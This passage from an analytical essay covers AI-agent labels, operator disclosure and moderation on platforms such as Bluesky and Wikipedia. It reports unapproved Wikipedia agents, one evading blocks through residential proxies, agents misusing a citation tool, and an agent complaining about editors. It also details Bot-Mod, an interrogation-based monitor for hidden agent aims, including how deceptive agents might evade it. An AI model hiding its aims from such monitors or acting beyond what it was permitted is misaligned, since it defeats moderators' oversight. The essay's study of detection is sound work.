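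*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports much the same result for conversation. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their views by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot had been instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on their trust in it or on how right they thought they were afterward.

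People can't learn much from a label if they already know what they are talking to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of each group said afterward that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who hadn't seen a label remembered seeing one.

Readers of a social feed are much less sure whether a person or an AI wrote what they are reading. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in online teams. The 786 participants did no better than chance at telling the agents from human teammates. They relied on clues such as speed and fluency, which had little to do with who was human. In Gallegos and colleagues' unlabelled group, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A bot label on a social account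 would give many readers new information, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results don't settle whether labels are useful in feeds.

Gallegos and colleagues' result suggests that learning about an argument's author may not make the argument less persuasive. An argument based on facts may be about equally persuasive whoever makes it. Personal testimony is different, because a label can contradict it. Many of the Zurich accounts relied on invented life stories, which a bot label would have contradicted.

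### When labels lower trust

Two experiments from 2019 found much larger effects. Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by about 80%. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated cooperation game with bots or other people. Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than people did, but lost this advantage when the researchers disclosed that they were bots.

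The sales result and the newer persuasion studies may differ because customers can end a sales call at once, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete two rounds of chat. They acknowledge that they couldn't test whether disclosure makes people avoid the conversation altogether. Avoidance could be the label's main effect on a social platform, where readers can scroll past any account.

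Later work suggests that a bot's behaviour can affect cooperation more than its identity does. Oda and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut in which, according to its title, behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in mixed groups. They also cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found that rewards and punishments help people overcome a bias against partners they assume are machines.

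Labels seem to affect people's opinion of a source more than they affect its influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. But Gallegos and colleagues measured changes in people's views and found no such effect. People may rate an argument lower because a machine wrote it and still be persuaded by it.

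The loss of trust can extend to whoever uses the AI. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Disclosing AI use made people and organisations seem less legitimate and so less trustworthy, even to participants who had already suspected they were using AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that trust fell less among people with a positive view of AI. The experiments suggest that a newspaper that named itself as the operator of an agent like Harbour Digest could lose some of its readers' trust, though they weren't about bots.

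Labelled posts also get less engagement. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* summarises research based on eight experiments and a million TikTok posts, in which posts received 7 to 8% fewer likes when people knew that AI had helped make them. The drop disappeared when using the AI seemed to take effort. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that researchers at Copenhagen Business School found the largest drop for emotional posts. If the same holds for accounts, a label would reduce engagement more for an agent that offers sympathy than for a bot that posts tide tables.

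Lin and Zhang tested whether labels help people judge which posts to trust. They asked 433 people to rate the credibility of accurate and false social media posts about science, with and without an AI label. The label made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible, which narrowed the gap between them. Labels on bot accounts may work differently from labels on posts. But a label that only identifies an account as a bot also gives readers no information about accuracy, so it could improve their judgement only if they already had a good idea of which tasks software does well.

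### Trust in accounts without a label

astral100 argued that honest labels could make undeclared agents more convincing, because readers would assume that an unlabelled account belonged to a person. The closest evidence comes from warnings on disputed content. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, and this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain how they chose which items to label, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

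AI labels could raise or lower readers' trust in unlabelled content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the possibility that readers will assume unlabelled text is human-written and trust false claims in it more. It also cites research in which misinformation labels lowered trust in unrelated information. Seeing many bot labels might similarly make readers suspicious of every account.

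People may also trust labelled accounts less when they see them alongside unlabelled ones. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles written by humans and said that AI had written some of them. Participants trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles, which the researchers called the "Replicant Effect". Social feeds contain a similar mixture, so experiments that show each person a single message or chatbot may underestimate how much a bot label lowers trust.

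None of these studies directly tests astral100's claim. Labelling honest bots makes it more likely that an unlabelled account belongs to a person, so readers may be right to trust unlabelled accounts slightly more. They would be wrong, though, to take a human author as proof of honesty.

Researchers could test whether labelling some bots makes people trust undeclared bots more. Two groups would see the same feed of ordinary people, honest bots and one undeclared bot posing as a nurse, but only one group would see labels on the honest bots. If that group trusted the false nurse more, the labels would have helped the deception. A third group could see the labels along with a notice that operators choose whether to use them, which would show whether the notice prevents this misplaced trust.

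### Disclosing the operator and purpose

The best evidence that disclosing more than the word "bot" helps also comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. Another group in their experiment saw the AI label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions. The card showed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade people, and that it had been told to hide its goal.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested a more specific disclosure, a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The table compares the two experiments. A standard deviation measures how spread out participants' answers were.

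| Experiment | What people learned | Opinion of the chatbot | Its influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is AI | No meaningful change | Moved views by 13.1 points, against 12.6 without a label |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | It is AI, and what its instructions are | About 5 points colder on a 100-point scale than with the label alone | Moved views by 6.3 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | It is AI | No detectable change | No detectable change |
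| Ibrahim and colleagues | It is AI and may flatter them | Trust in its morals fell by 0.18 standard deviations | No detectable change |

Showing participants the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence, with the estimated effect in the same direction for all 60 policy issues. It also made them more supportive of penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. The warning about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, but they remained about as sure that they had been right in their conflict and no more willing to repair the relationship. This may be because people can know that a chatbot flatters its users and still enjoy hearing that they did nothing wrong. A warning about what a chatbot "may" do is also weaker than proof of what somebody told it to do.

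The first experiment gives only limited support for purpose statements because it tested something stronger. All the groups had already heard that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even the unlabelled group had a good idea of the purpose. The instruction to hide the goal may have been what put people on guard, and few operators would publish that voluntarily. A purpose field that said "promotes cycling policy" might have had much less effect.

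The experiment also didn't test whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones, so it isn't evidence that people became better at judging what to trust. Halving a chatbot's influence protects people from a misleading campaign, but it also makes an accurate public health campaign less effective.

In Vuk and colleagues' chatroom, the tag "(Moderator)" gave some information about Alex's role. In versions without an AI label, people raised significantly more arguments when Alex had this tag than when it had none. However, the software also highlighted the moderator's messages in orange, which may have drawn more attention to them. The difference between moderator and participant was much smaller, and no longer significant, when both tags included "AI".

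None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming the operator. A new experiment could do so with four versions of the same profile. For Harbour Digest, the first would have only a bot label. The second would add "Run by the Harbour Gazette", the third would add "Summarises local news" instead, and the fourth would include both. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, so a similar experiment with four groups would need about 2,800 people.

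Each participant would rate two agents with the same kind of profile, one that summarised articles accurately and one that distorted them. The ratings would show whether disclosure helped people trust the accurate agent over the other. The researchers should also repeat the test with an operator that readers had reason to distrust, such as a marketing firm hired by the mayor. If people responded to the newspaper and the firm in the same way, they would be responding to the presence of a name rather than to who the operator was.

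### Attie

In late March 2026, Bluesky introduced Attie, an AI assistant that helps people design their own feeds. Its account openly belonged to an AI product. *Bluesky's new AI tool Attie is already the most blocked account*, a post by highplainsdem (2026) on the forum Democratic Underground, quotes a TechCrunch report that about 125,000 users had blocked the account within days. MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app* reports 142,695 blocks and 2,259 followers by 31 March, or about 63 blocks per follower.

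People who blocked Attie were reacting to a product as well as to a declared AI account, so the blocks don't prove that people reject such accounts. heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* reported that Attie was still in a closed beta, so most of those who blocked it can't have tried it. Some may have objected to AI in general, and others to Bluesky spending its time on an AI assistant. The account disclosed all at once that Attie was AI, who ran it and what it was for, and there was no unlabelled version for comparison. Knowing that Bluesky was the operator may have increased the number of blocks, because users annoyed with the company had an obvious account to block.

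Blocks on Bluesky can also be a form of protest. ForkLog's *Bluesky's AI Service Ranks High in Platform Blocks* reports that the only account with more blocks than Attie was US Vice President J.D. Vance's, with over 180,000, and those blocks had nothing to do with automation. A 2026 study summarised by Queen Mary University of London found that community blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of Bluesky content, and that blocked accounts tend to be among the most popular and politically engaged. Attie's total therefore partly reflects how many people had heard of it.

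Openly automated accounts can also be popular. The Gender Pay Gap Bot, which replied to British employers on Twitter with their own pay figures, had more than 247,000 followers by March 2023. Its followers evidently liked what it did, and many Bluesky users disliked what Attie represented, so these reactions don't isolate the effect of the label. To estimate that effect, researchers would have to compare labelled and unlabelled agents that posted similar things to similar audiences.

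### When everyone knows the accounts are AI

On Social.AI, a person posts and AI followers reply. Users know that nobody else there is human. In *When Nobody Around Is Real*, Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) analysed 883 public comments about the app and asked 20 people to use it for a week and keep a diary. The study shows how people respond when disclosure is complete, but it can't measure the effect of disclosure because it didn't vary what people knew.

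The diaries contain 24 mentions of feeling supported and 17 of feeling popular. One participant compared getting so many replies to being a celebrity. Others felt pressure to answer their AI followers, or guilt that the software kept generating replies for their amusement. Knowing that an account is automated evidently doesn't stop people from responding to it socially, so a label may do little to keep them from becoming attached to an agent or feeling obliged to it.

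Disclosure may still weaken the comfort an agent provides. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people felt less supported when they knew a response came from an AI. In the diaries, though, most complaints were about the quality of the replies. The most common were that the replies were too alike (80 mentions) and that the emotional connection was shallow (41). One participant felt lonelier by the fifth day than if he hadn't used the app. These users had known from the start that their followers were AI, so disclosure can't explain why they became less happy with them over the week.

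The public comments were more about the wider internet. Twenty-eight were about the difficulty of telling people from AI, including one from somebody who was hurt when others accused them of being a bot. A reliable label could help with this problem on ordinary platforms, but Social.AI can't show how well it would work because each user there interacts only with bots.

### Long exposure on a real feed

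Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Participants read one message or had one short conversation, and they had good reason to pay attention. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of those who saw only the AI label remembered it. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts a day could easily miss a small badge. Even Oda and colleagues, who ran their experiment on a real platform, gave each person at most one award and looked mainly at the next 12 hours.

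Months of exposure could weaken or strengthen a label's effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their detailed disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it. But labels could also help readers learn from experience which kinds of bots are reliable. Someone who has compared a tide-table bot with the actual tides for a year has good reason to trust it, and may learn to distrust labelled accounts that post careless art criticism. A ten-minute experiment would not detect this learning.

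Labelling errors would also matter more over time. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels on images, found that users' trust in labels is fragile when some are wrong, and called for research on repeated exposure. A reader who saw a friend wrongly labelled as a bot, or discovered that a favourite unlabelled account was one, might start ignoring labels altogether.

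A platform could measure these effects by showing a new label to a random half of its users for six months and comparing whom the two halves follow, reply to and block. It would also need to compare the accuracy of the posts they share, because engagement doesn't measure whether trust is better placed. But the half without the label would be interacting with bots that the platform knew about and hadn't disclosed, and hiding the only notice that an agent is AI could break the law in the EU. The platform could more easily justify showing everyone the basic label and only half of them the operator's name and the agent's purpose.

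## How moderators use declared information

Declared information can help moderators in six ways when they must decide how to respond to a complaint about a labelled account. Each way depends on a particular part of the declaration.

| Use | What the operator must declare | What happens if this is false or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports | Automation | Moderators investigate a bot as if a person ran it |
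| Applying different posting limits | Automation | The bot gets a person's limits |
| Filtering | Automation | People who filter out bots still see it |
| Contacting the operator | Operator | The complaint reaches the wrong person or nobody |
| Comparing behaviour with the stated purpose | Purpose and limits on behaviour | An agent with a hidden aim can pass the check |
| Acting against all of an operator's accounts | Operator | Moderators miss some accounts or punish somebody innocent |

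On Bluesky, some sorting happens before a moderator opens a report. According to atproto's guide to setting up labelling services, each service publishes whether it reviews single records or whole accounts, and which reasons for a report it accepts. A service that identifies undeclared bots could accept only reports about accounts. Its staff could assess them in Ozone, atproto's web tool for reports, and immediately close any complaint that an account with a bot label was secretly a bot. A false label could mislead them, for example if a person who wrote insults by hand labelled the account as a bot and blamed a malfunction.

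Posting limits often differ for people and bots because software can post continuously. X's developer guidelines ban automated likes without exception, although people can like posts by hand. X can enforce this ban even against undeclared bots if they use its API, because it sees every API request. A volunteer moderator on another site may see only the posts, and so needs the label to know which limits apply.

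Filtering out labelled bots reduces clutter, but it can also help a bot avoid scrutiny. Wikipedia leaves approved bots' edits out of its default list of recent changes so that a bot tidying thousands of categories doesn't bury other people's edits. Volunteers check that list for vandalism, so a vandal who could turn on the bot flag would escape much of their attention. Bluesky lets operators label their own accounts, which Wikipedia does not. This is harmless if the label only lets users hide an account, but would be risky if it also hid the account from moderators.

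Contacting the operator helps only if they respond. Wikipedia expects operators to answer complaints promptly on the site. They can also offer email or a GitHub page, but these can't replace on-site contact because GitHub requires another registration and email can reveal who the complainant is. Some complaints can be resolved without the operator. For example, X requires a bot to stop contacting anyone who tells it to stop.

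Moderators usually need to know both the operator and the purpose to act against several accounts. X prohibits multiple accounts that serve the same purpose, but allows one operator to run separate weather bots for New York and Los Angeles. Wikipedia treats every bot as an alternative account of its operator. For example, if an administrator loses their powers over misconduct, their bots lose them too. Moderators should take such steps only after confirming who the operator is. Otherwise, the city library could lose its account because of Ferry Facts, even if it doesn't run that bot.

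### How Wikipedia approves bots

English Wikipedia has the most developed system for comparing a bot's behaviour with its purpose. Under its bot policy as of May 2024, an operator needs approval for each task before the bot starts. The Bot Approvals Group, made up of technically experienced volunteers chosen by the community, decides whether to approve the task.

Suppose the Harbour Gazette moves its online archive and breaks thousands of links in Wikipedia articles. An editor offers to run a bot that replaces the old addresses. She creates a separate account with "Bot" in its name and identifies her own account on the bot's user page. She then files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, whether it needs a person's help, how often it will run and how fast it will edit. The request also links to any discussion where other editors agreed they wanted the work done. The voyager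 and January formats have room for much of the same information, but not the editing rate.

A member of the group normally approves a short trial next, perhaps of 50 edits. The operator has to supervise the bot, review its edits and repair its mistakes, while other editors comment and ask questions. If problems appear, the group can extend the trial or decline the request. The group can also skip the trial if the task is simple and uncontroversial, especially if it trusts the operator.

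Once the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (a volunteer who can change accounts' rights) adds the bot flag. The flag hides the bot's edits from the default list and relaxes some technical limits. By general agreement, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster, and it should work more slowly if the task isn't urgent.

The approval covers only the requested task and small changes to it. The policy's example is a bot that archives old discussions for one group of editors. Its operator can adjust how old a discussion must be, but should probably file another request before archiving a second group's discussions. If the link-fixing bot began to delete citations it classified as unreliable, any administrator could block it without showing that the deletions were wrong.

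Editors who find a minor fault in a bot write to its operator. For a serious fault, they first use the stop button that many bots have on their user pages, then talk to the operator. If there is no button, they can ask administrators for a block, but must notify the operator. The community can also re-examine a bot's approval and revoke it or add conditions.

A Wikipedia bot trial can't rule out deception, because an operator could run a well-behaved bot for 50 edits and then change the program. But Wikipedia archives every approval request, so the operator can't quietly remove a promise from it, as they could from a record on the AT Protocol. Other editors can also read the request and watch the trial, whereas operators who want X's approval for an AI reply bot apply to the company through a support form.

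The process works best for repetitive work. An AI agent that chooses its own edits can't easily state in advance what they will be. The policy also bars unsupervised bots from most changes that require human judgement, even spelling corrections. The exceptions are tasks where the operator can show that no mistakes will occur, and tasks the community agrees to allow unsupervised, such as reverting vandalism with an accepted error rate.

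### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist created several articles on English Wikipedia without applying for approval. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how volunteers who check new articles recognised AI-style writing and challenged the account on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude and added this to its user page. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor then blocked the account.

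The agent still needed approval despite its disclosure. Gizmodo reports that it was blocked for running unapproved bot scripts, and that it conceded on its blog that the block was in line with the policy.

A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked it what its purpose had been. It answered at length and named a person as its operator. Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing users' identities, and editors couldn't tell whether the name was correct or whether any human had approved publishing it. An agent's claim about its operator is therefore much less useful than one the operator has confirmed.

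An editor tried the string again, but this time it didn't work, and the agent drafted a formal complaint about the editors' conduct. Public code records contained evidence that the agent's operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, a person was following events closely enough to intervene, although the agent's user page made the agent itself responsible for checking its work.

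On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had declared nothing. It made AI-written edits to a range of articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. Administrators blocked both accounts, but only TomWikiAssist had answered editors' questions. Ilyas Lebleu, who blocked TomWikiAssist, told ForkLog that the community had been lucky to meet an agent that was open about itself, because others have reasons to hide.

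The editors debated whether their rules were adequate. Some argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" already covered AI agents. Others replied that an agent can edit at a person's pace and so stay within limits on speed and volume. One editor thought it made no practical difference whether TomWikiAssist was an agent or a person pretending to be one, since the community would respond the same way.

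Later that month, English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline that Lebleu had proposed. The old one had banned only new articles written from scratch by AI, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Lebleu told the site that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". The new text, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces, prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to make basic copyedits to their own writing and to translate from other Wikipedias, under certain conditions. The guideline applies to the text, so an agent can't avoid it by declaring itself. A declared agent could presumably still apply for approval to repair links.

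In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated. The edits were on pages that general readers don't see, and almost all were tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). But Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that some were attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. The foundation had to investigate to connect the edits with OpenAI. If the agents had named their operator, a volunteer who noticed a strange test edit could have asked the company about it.

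### Rules in other communities

Rules in other communities range from r/changemyview's ban to Hachyderm's labels and posting limits. On Libera.Chat, a network of text chat channels, a bot may join a channel only with permission from that channel's operators.

People nevertheless kept connecting AI agents without asking, according to Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). Some of the people running the agents sent emails suggesting they didn't think the policy applied to their software. Some may have been looking for an excuse, but a community that wants its bot rule to cover AI agents would do well to mention them by name.

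Libera.Chat also assumes that a language model might take any action that the software around it allows. An operator's promise that an agent "replies only when mentioned" therefore gives little assurance if the program could reply to anyone, and the operator would have to remove that ability. This precaution is sensible because a model may not follow its instructions, but it gives moderators less reason to rely on declared limits.

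Even with full disclosure, a moderator can overrule users' decisions about an AI agent. 404 Media's *Anthropic Exec Forces AI Chatbot on Gay Discord Community, Members Flee* describes a group of gay gamers who knew that the Claude chatbot in their community was an AI made by Anthropic. They used that knowledge to vote for a compromise that would confine it to its own channel, but Jason Clinton, a moderator who was also an Anthropic executive, overrode them.

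A community can also restrict who posts without identifying any bots. In March 2026, 83 AI accounts from a project called deadpost.ai flooded a feed for ATmosphereConf, a conference about the AT Protocol. Many of their posts sounded reasonable on their own, according to *When the Agents Showed Up* (Nighthaven, 2026). Patrick Singletary, a community member, proposed limiting the feed to registered subscribers. This would have worked whether or not the accounts were labelled as AI, but it would have excluded people who had not registered.

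### Questioning an agent about its purpose

Moderators can question an agent to look for a hidden aim, which they can't find by checking its public promises. Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues built a system called Bot-Mod that does this automatically (*Moderation by Interrogation*, 2026). It classifies the agent's aim as one of five types: ordinary participation without a hidden agenda, disguised promotion, pushing a political or ideological agenda while sounding even-handed, coaxing others into revealing information or taking some action, and spam made to look helpful.

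Bot-Mod starts with a single post or comment. A language model acting as the moderator estimates from the text how likely each aim is. Bot-Mod then asks the agent up to three questions, each based on a technique from investigative interviewing:

- It asks how the agent decided where to post or reply, which a deceptive agent may not expect.
- It asks for details that someone could check, such as links the agent has shared.
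- It claims to be fairly confident that the agent serves some outside goal, and invites the agent to correct it.

There are four versions of each question and Bot-Mod picks one at random, so operators can't prepare an agent for the exact wording.

The moderator model doesn't judge whether the answers sound honest. Bot-Mod gives it each of the five aims in turn, as if that aim were its own, and measures how probable the agent's answer would then be. It updates the weight of each aim as follows:

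new weight = old weight × exp(15.4 × (s − m))

Here, s is the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under that aim, and m is the usual figure for answers to that kind of question. Bot-Mod then rescales the five weights so they add up to one.

Suppose that, based on the post, ordinary participation is 70% likely and disguised promotion is 30% likely. The agent's first answer scores 0.05 above the usual figure for promotion and 0.02 below the usual figure for ordinary participation. The odds of promotion rise by a factor of exp(15.4 × 0.07), or about 2.9, which makes promotion 56% likely. Bot-Mod flags an agent if the combined probability of the four harmful aims is at least 50% when the questions end. It stops early if the probability that the agent's aim is harmful, or that it is harmless, reaches 98%.

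The researchers tested Bot-Mod on invented agents in settings taken from Moltbook. GPT-5 wrote the agents' hidden instructions, and three small language models played the agents. The test used 1,890 posts and comments from seven communities also used to calibrate the system, and 2,196 from six new communities.

| Result | Familiar communities | New communities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful agents that Bot-Mod caught | 67% | 58% |
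| Harmless agents that it wrongly flagged | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Harmless agents that it would have wrongly flagged without asking questions | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| F1 score with questions | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| F1 score without questions | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The F1 score combines the share of harmful agents caught with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. Questioning raised the score in both settings but increased false alarms in the familiar communities.

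More than 40% of the test items came from harmful agents, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be on most platforms. If 50 agents in 1,000 were harmful, then at the rates for familiar communities Bot-Mod would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag 86 of the other 950. About seven in ten flags would be mistakes, so a flag would be a poor reason to suspend an agent without looking more closely at it first. Moderators could concentrate on the cases where Bot-Mod reached 98% certainty, since it was right in about 93% of them, but only about a fifth of the items reached that level.

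The researchers also told the harmful agents to behave harmlessly if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them than it did without this instruction, apparently because an agent that suddenly insists on its innocence doesn't sound like an ordinary participant. When a language model read the same answers and judged them directly, the instruction reduced the share it caught by 11 to 13 percentage points. Al-Lawati and colleagues didn't test more capable agents, or agents trained to deceive. An operator who knew how Bot-Mod works could also coach an agent to answer like an ordinary participant.

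Bot-Mod has to fit every agent into one of five categories, and it isn't designed for agents that do harm by accident, such as a faulty storm-warning bot. In the experiment, it wasn't given any declared purposes. A moderator could add the declared purpose as a sixth possibility. If an agent declared as a news summariser answered far more like a political campaigner, the moderator would have grounds to investigate. An agent that openly declared itself a campaigner would need different treatment, because the harmful aims Bot-Mod looks for all involve disguise.

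### A news agent and an election

Suppose Harbour Digest, the newspaper agent whose operator declared that it replies only when mentioned, starts replying to strangers a week before a mayoral election. Someone who posted about the candidate Marsh reports an unrequested reply claiming that Marsh plans to close the ferry terminal. The moderator finds 40 similar replies from the same afternoon.

If the account has only a bot label, the moderator's options depend on the site's rules. Hachyderm allows bots to reply only to posts that tag them, so a moderator there could stop the replies based on the label alone. X also requires the other user to have engaged first. A forum like r/changemyview could remove the account for being a bot. On a site with no special rules for bots, the moderator would have to judge the replies as if a person had written them, and 40 polite replies about an election might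 be allowed. The label also doesn't show whether the software has malfunctioned or somebody ordered the replies.

Now suppose Harbour Digest's declaration names the Harbour Gazette as its operator, and the newspaper's account confirms it. The moderator can pause the agent's replies and ask the newspaper for an explanation. The editor may find that a new instruction to promote election coverage made the agent seek out strangers, and can correct the instruction. If the editor knows nothing about the replies, somebody may have taken over the agent's account, and the moderator should suspend it until the newspaper regains control. The moderator can also check whether the newspaper's other agents are behaving the same way. If the newspaper hasn't confirmed that it operates Harbour Digest, the moderator shouldn't restrict any of the newspaper's accounts because of what the agent did.

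The purpose statement helps the moderator identify what the agent did wrong. Harbour Digest declares that it summarises the newspaper's articles and answers questions about them. Posting about the election fits that purpose, since the newspaper covers elections, but replying to people who haven't mentioned Harbour Digest does not. The moderator can confirm this by looking at the 40 posts the agent replied to, without having to decide whether the replies were fair to Marsh. This is useful during an election, when removing political claims can look partisan. The same test would apply to an agent that praised Marsh.

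The moderator could reasonably stop the replies but let the agent keep posting summaries. The moderator would tell the newspaper which promise the agent had broken, and lift the restriction once the fault was fixed. If the replies started again, suspending the agent would be justified. The claim about the ferry terminal needs a separate check, because a false claim can mislead voters even in a reply that somebody requested.

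If the declared purpose were false and the newspaper had built the agent to defeat Marsh, restricting the replies would still protect strangers from unwanted messages, but it wouldn't stop the agent from slanting its summaries.

### Lenient treatment and automatic suspicion

Moderators may be too patient with a declared agent because its operator seems honest. If Harbour Digest sent 20 replies an hour, it would send another 240 while the moderator waited 12 hours for the newspaper to answer. Wikipedia's procedure for serious faults avoids this problem, since it is to stop the bot first and then talk to its operator.

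Lenient rules for labelled accounts could also lead dishonest operators to adopt the label. Wikipedia can reasonably hide approved bots' edits from the default list because reviewers have usually watched the bot in a trial. A platform that relaxed its posting limits for every self-labelled account would have relaxed them for Curation Lab, which posted unwanted art criticism. Operators should have to earn higher limits through a trial or a record of good behaviour.

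The opposite risk is that people treat a bot as suspicious just because it is labelled. The main example is Amebo, the labelled conference bot that Bluesky suspended without explanation on its first day. astral100 reports that the bot was open-source and ran on Claude, and that its creator appealed, received no response and had to open a backup account before Bluesky restored the original.

astral100 suspects that openness exposed Amebo to enforcement, because Bluesky had left the undeclared accounts Promptslinger and alexavee.me alone. That is possible, but the accounts differed in other ways. Amebo was new, and a new account that answers many people quickly can resemble spam whether or not it has a label. Bluesky may also have been more alert than usual because of the deadpost.ai accounts that flooded the conference feed. Nighthaven's report on the conference describes that flood but doesn't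 mention Amebo, so it can't confirm either explanation. The details of the suspension come from astral100, which has an interest in how platforms treat labelled agents.

In an earlier case, Bluesky suspended an AI-related account and later reactivated it, without a bot label being involved. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes how the account's owner, a developer, had announced a dataset of two million Bluesky posts during a dispute over an earlier dataset.

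The same dispute suggests that users' reactions could be as much of a problem as moderators' decisions. The developer who made the first dataset worked with the AI company Hugging Face, and Yan reports that many of the company's other researchers and developers ended up on anti-AI blocklists. Naming an operator could likewise turn people against bots uninvolved in a controversy. If users reported Amebo because they disliked AI, the label could have contributed to its suspension even with moderators handling every report impartially.

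Bluesky could test whether labels influence its moderators by giving two groups of moderators the same reports and hiding the bot label from one group. If the group that saw the label suspended more accounts for the same behaviour, that would be good evidence for astral100's inference. Bluesky would also have to compare how often users report labelled and unlabelled bots that behave alike, since the label might attract reports before any moderator sees the account.

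A simpler protection would be to require moderators to tell the operator of a labelled bot which rule the bot broke. On a platform that allows bots, being a bot wouldn't count as breaking a rule. Amebo's creator could then have fixed the problem or contested the decision, instead of having to guess what had gone wrong.
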